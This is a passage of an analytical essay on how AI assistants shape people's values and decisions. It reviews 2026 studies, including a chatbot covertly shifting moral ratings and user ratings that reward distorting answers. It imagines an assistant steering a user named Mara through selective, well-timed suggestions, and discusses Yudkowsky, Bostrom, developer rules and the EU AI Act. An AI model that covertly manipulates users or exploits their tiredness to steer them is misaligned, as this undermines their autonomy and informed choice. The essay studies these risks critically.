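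Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied how AI systems that were not set up to persuade affect people's values. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of considerations that AI had written. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, people who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who had read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

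A change that fades so quickly is hardly a new set of values. It could still matter if someone makes a lasting decision before it fades, such as accepting a job in another city the same afternoon she discussed it with a chatbot. But Rahman and colleagues measured advice to strangers, not decisions about people's own lives, and they did not find that the advice became more alike.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then secretly tried to change some of their ratings, arguing for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness,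 which happened with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later.

Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger with time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The design could also produce a shift without any persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The comparison scenarios started with an average near the middle, so they would not have revealed this. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also infer that people were unaware of the influence, because participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, but someone can notice an attempt to persuade her without finding it convincing. Even if the effect is real, someone can judge nepotism less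 harshly without wanting to practise it.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI changes what people want. In this randomised trial, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal topics, some impersonal ones, and others could discuss anything. Before the trial, they said whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, and whether they would take it to a human. The study reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. This may not be manipulation. If Mara confided in a chatbot for a month because a researcher told her to, she might discover that it helped. But she might also get out of the habit of ringing her friends and prefer the chatbot for that reason, without ever having compared the two.

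Experiments on volunteers don't show how often AI has similar effects in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for potential to distort people's beliefs, lead them to judge by values that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

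A conversation can have the potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions without doing so. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They found no clear cases of distorted value judgements, but they saw each conversation in isolation, and someone whose values had changed might not mention it or know. Their method could not detect the slow change that Mara's assistant would bring about.

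Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which creates the incentive we would expect from the example of the novels. The effect on training may be weaker, though. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, and then use its predictions as the reward. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick answers, distorting answers became neither much more nor much less common.

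### Reasons that Mara could check

People usually think better of argument than of other ways to change someone's mind, because the listener can examine an argument and reject it. The persuasive AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did use argument, making about 37 factual claims per conversation in replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

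The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. One explanation is that they took a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, the AI changed their minds through the number of reasons it gave, not their content. Another is that, with 37 claims, the AI was more likely to hit on one that really mattered to the listener, in which case her own assessment of it helped change her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

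A person who is offered reasons also needs the time and the means to check them, and her opinion should depend on whether they are true. An assistant that gave Mara three claims with their sources and let her think about them overnight would be less persuasive and leave more of the decision to her.

Tastes are harder to check than claims. Suppose training has led the assistant to steer Mara toward less writing and more singing, because it can satisfy her more easily that way. It tells her that a local choir needs altos. She goes and finds out for herself whether she enjoys it, just as Leo did after a doctor secretly gave him a wish for company. A good friend might also tell her about the choir. But the assistant has learned that she agrees to almost anything after an evening of marking, so it mentions the choir then, and it never shows her a writing competition. Every suggestion is honest,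 and she can turn each one down, but she cannot examine what the assistant left out or why.

A better assistant would tell Mara what it was aiming for and point out changes she might have missed. In June, it could tell her that she has written half as much since March and ask whether she meant to. She could then decide for herself, which the original offer doesn't let her do. The assistant would have to ask early, because if Mara no longer cared about writing, she would probably say that everything was fine.

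People also have good reason to want help changing. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate, such as a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love music. An assistant could help her choose pieces she was ready for and notice when she was bored. If it refused to influence her, advertisers and friends still would, and most of them would never ask what sort of person she hoped to become. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about educational and therapeutic systems, whose main purpose may be to change people for the better.

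If Mara wanted to care less about reviews and more about her sentences, an assistant that helped her do so would increase her self-authorship. This is the best case for her fourth offer, but it supports a different assistant. The one she has been offered would move her towards whatever satisfied her most.

### Help that leaves nothing to decide

Even an honest assistant that is always right can take over decisions that people might have made themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent its words more or less unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They would have had less to regret if the messages had worked, but a man whose girlfriend fell in love with sentences Claude wrote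 has not fully courted her himself.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguishes two dangers in help from something much more capable than ourselves. People may stop making an effort because they expect to be rescued. The help may also be so thorough that it breaks the link between what they choose and what happens to them.

To illustrate the second danger, he imagines an AI that aims for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. On one view, you did 99.975% of the work. On another, your work made no difference, because if you were going to earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. An AI that gave you $1,000,000 regardless would have helped you far more, but every dollar you earned would still have added to your total. A third AI might give you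 the same million because it aimed for you to end up with exactly $1,999,750.

| What the AI does | If you work | If you do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Brings you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Brings you to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

If you work, the second and third AIs hand over the same sum. There is still a reason to care which of them helped you, because they differ in how they reached the decision and also, as one of Yudkowsky's readers commented, in what would have happened if you had chosen otherwise. The AI's reason therefore affects your options, unlike the cafeteria owner's reason for putting the bacon on a low shelf, which didn't affect the man's. The slave's options likewise depended on whether his kindly master would have stopped him.

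Mara's assistant could be like any of these. If it improved her introductions to people but let the friendships succeed or fail, her choices would still matter. If it quietly made up for every bad decision, so that she ended each year about equally content whatever she did, she would still make decisions, but they would change very little.

Yudkowsky tentatively proposes improving the rules of the world rather than stepping in for individuals. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, without expecting it to make exceptions for them. They could use better rules in the same way if the rules were stable and simple enough to understand. One reader replied that rules good enough to give us what we want might be too complicated for us to follow. A personal assistant is also almost the opposite of gravity, because its whole value lies in adapting to its user. For some purposes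 we plainly want that. Yudkowsky himself says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did.

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a much more extreme case, supposing that we develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. Human effort is no longer necessary for any practical purpose, and human nature becomes "fully malleable". Even shopping for pleasure looks pointless if a machine can predict better than you can what you will like. You could still choose your own curtains, but you would know that the machine would probably have chosen better ones.

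In such a world, Mara's judgement would have lost most of its instrumental value. She would have reason to keep deciding things for herself only if deciding was worth something in itself, or if she was doing something nobody could do for her, such as being a friend. She might also mind having so little to decide, but the machines could stop her minding. Bostrom treats the question of what would give such lives meaning as a philosophical problem, not a reason to avoid the technology. Anyone who thinks self-authorship has only instrumental value should find the part of the problem that concerns self-authorship fairly easy.

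### What developers and the law forbid

Some developers publish rules for how their models should influence people. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic regards that as a warning sign. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would endorse that reliance if they reflected on it.

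In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own, and counts psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as ways of steering. It also tells them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Anthropic's rule would exclude an assistant that brought up the choir only when Mara was tired, even if the choir was good for her. OpenAI's rule is less clear about this case, since an assistant that aims only at her satisfaction arguably has no agenda of its own. Anthropic's test of reflection has a weakness, because years of reliance on an assistant may affect what a person endorses. Published rules are also evidence only of what a company intends, and its models may behave differently.

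European law applies a different test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must cause her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else. A second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, has the same harm condition.

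Manipulation that benefits people and harms nobody therefore seems to fall outside both bans. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading. In them, the Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. A lawyer could argue that losing control over one's decisions is itself a significant harm. But the Act's recitals mention effects on physical and psychological health and on financial interests, and a benevolent controller would improve people's health and finances.

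Other laws may still apply. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders from distorting consumers' decisions in certain ways, and do not require proof that the consumer was worse off. But they cover only commercial decisions, so they might not apply to an assistant that moved Mara from her desk to a choir without selling her anything.
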